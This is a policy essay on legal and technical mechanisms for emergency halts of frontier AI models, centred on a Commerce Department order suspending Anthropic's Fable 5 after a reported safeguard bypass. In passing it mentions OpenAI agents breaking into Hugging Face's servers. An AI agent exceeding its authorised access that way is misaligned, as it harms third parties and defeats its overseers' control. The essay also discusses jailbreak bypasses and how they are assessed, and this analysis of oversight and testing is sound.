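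The government could share more of the evidence with employees who have clearance to see classified information. They would need to include someone who understands the safeguards and someone who can order a shutdown, since a cleared lawyer who may not repeat what they heard can do little to help the engineers. Developers employ many foreign nationals, who generally cannot get US clearances, so the person best able to judge the evidence may not be allowed to see it.

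If nobody suitable has a clearance, officials can write an unclassified summary. A US appeals court required something similar for foreign investment reviews in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). A Chinese-owned company had challenged an order to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and the court held that it should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, though not the classified material. In an AI emergency, officials might have to issue the order first, but they could still provide the summary within a day or two.

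Most of Anthropic's commitments after the episode involve giving information to the government. It agreed to provide earlier access to models and to report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse. This should help officials assess the next model, but it doesn't oblige them to tell Anthropic about a suspected foreign user.

### Can export law stop an AI model?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters about chip sales to China, but this one was unprecedented in its breadth. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said it also did not need approval from other departments.

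The main attraction of such an order is its speed. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the Fable 5 order, which is that if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

The legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if it happens inside the United States. But Fable 5 users only receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch", because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited a provision about military-intelligence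 users in a defined set of countries, such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners from every country.

The government could reply that access may eventually give away the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers and training on them (distillation). It could also reply that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority plausible but doubts that it clearly covers all remote use. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the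 order in court on 23 June.

Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor tool for an emergency halt because it restricts access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British hospital lost access. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who Rozenshtein notes could include researchers needed to fix the problem. According to Tech Policy Press, the department exempted those employees when it eased the controls on Mythos 5. An order to block the reported technique, or to suspend Fable's work on code until Anthropic had blocked it, would have targeted the danger officials described more directly.

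### What would a government have to prove?

Several proposals would replace this improvised power with one written for AI. On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted on 23 November that none of the three latest proposals was law, and criticised the California and federal plans for leaving their triggers undefined.

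| Proposal | Who could order a halt | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July) | A cabinet secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July) | The Department of Homeland Security, consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | An AI system that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | The Commerce Department | An imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
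| California's recommendations (18 November) | The state | An emergency involving a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act outline (19 November) | The federal government | A "serious and immediate danger" |

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rules of evidence. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and disobeying one could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. In June, these rules would have given Anthropic a place to demand the evidence, but only after it had switched the models off.

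The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid the hearing by giving a different reason, such as foreign military use. A stronger version would cover any order that has the effect of a halt.

The AI Kill Switch Act focuses on whether a shutdown would work. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The required consultation would include the official who oversees the intelligence agencies, which could help if the decisive fact is secret. But consultation within the government does not give the developer a chance to correct a mistake.

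California's plan is less detailed. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes a power to order an immediate shutdown, along with independent testing throughout a model's development. The testing could supply the evidence for a shutdown if officials receive the results in time. The legislature would still have to decide what counts as an emergency and who reviews a shutdown order. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act in January.

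*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces a plan from a bipartisan House group. The plan's phrase "serious and immediate danger" is flexible enough to cover unforeseen kinds of harm. Both sides of the June dispute could also use it to claim they were right. Officials could say that a bypass open to hundreds of millions of users was an immediate danger, and Anthropic could say that a few known bugs were not a serious one.

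### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft is much more specific because it sets its threshold in deaths and dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a plan that would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies set an acceptable number of deaths.

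The complaint about counting deaths is not very strong, since California's reporting law already uses almost the same figures and any threshold has to be set somewhere. A stronger objection is that the threshold would rule out too many halts. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen below it, so officials might have been unable to stop OpenAI's agents even while they were inside another company's servers. The June order would probably have fallen below it too, unless officials had secret evidence. Anthropic therefore has an interest in this threshold, though that does not make the threshold wrong.

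A law that sets a casualty figure also needs to state how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths would cause 100 deaths on average, while a 90% chance of 40 deaths would cause 36. If "risk" means any chance at all, the first case qualifies, and so does almost every powerful model. If it means the deaths must be more likely than not, neither case qualifies.

The usual standard of proof in civil courts, "more likely than not", would be too strict for a first order. In the previous section's example, stopping a model was worthwhile once the chance of danger passed 2%. A court that required more than 50% would forbid most of the halts worth making.

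But officials should not be able to keep a model off for weeks on a 2% suspicion that they never check. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a warning is right, and they halt the model for three days while testers investigate. The testers would confirm 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones:

- if they confirm the danger, its probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 67%
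- if they do not, it falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855) = 1.2%

In the second case the probability is below 2%, so the halt should end. A law could follow the same logic by allowing a short halt order on limited evidence and letting it expire unless the government produces more.

The review can be fast, as it is in aviation law. When the US aviation regulator suspends or revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate board whether there really was an emergency. The board must rule within five days. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June, 12 days before its models came back.

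### Could officials judge a technical report within hours?

Kessler told Congress that CAISI is responsible for assessing frontier models. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked CAISI about the Amazon report before the letter went out. According to Anthropic, CAISI staff considered Fable's safeguards strong by the end of the month. They may have earlier advised that the safeguards were inadequate, then changed their minds. If they thought the safeguards strong all along, either nobody asked them or the department had other reasons to act.

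A tester with the report could have done part of the assessment within hours by giving the same code and request to Fable 5 and several older models, then comparing the answers. This comparison, which is roughly what Anthropic did afterwards, would have shown whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs two simulated networks for measuring hacking ability, and Kahn reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both. Testers could have run Fable 5 on these networks using the Amazon technique. If it had completed both, officials would have had strong evidence that the bypass unlocked the abilities they feared. Failure would have been weaker evidence of safety, because a different bypass might still have worked.

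No team could have found out in an afternoon whether somebody would soon discover a worse bypass, since thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not settled the question. Officials have to prepare for this kind of judgement in advance, by testing the safeguards before release and writing down what sort of bypass would change their minds.

There was also no agreed scale for such findings. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its partners. It scores a bypass on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right, and high on the last, because it only requires typing three words. A scale like this would have shown that the two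 sides were talking about different things, though it would not have ended the argument. Developers should not be the only ones to set the scores, because a low score keeps their products on sale.

The UK institute began with far more money than its US counterpart. The UK government put an initial £100 million into the body that became its institute in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor for 2024. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That is more than 12 times the $8 million a year that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for an office to receive and sort reports. The export control bureau sent the June letter but relies on CAISI to assess models. It was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

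Besides money, a quick assessment requires testers with permanent access to the current public models and their safeguards, a few people on call at weekends, and a direct line to whoever signs the order. Both sides must also be willing to accept the testers' findings. According to Kahn, Axios reported that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have made matters worse because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Willison (2026) notes that she has advised the government on cybersecurity and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. A short list of reviewers, agreed before any dispute and cleared to see secret evidence, would make it harder for either side to dismiss a finding because of who made it.
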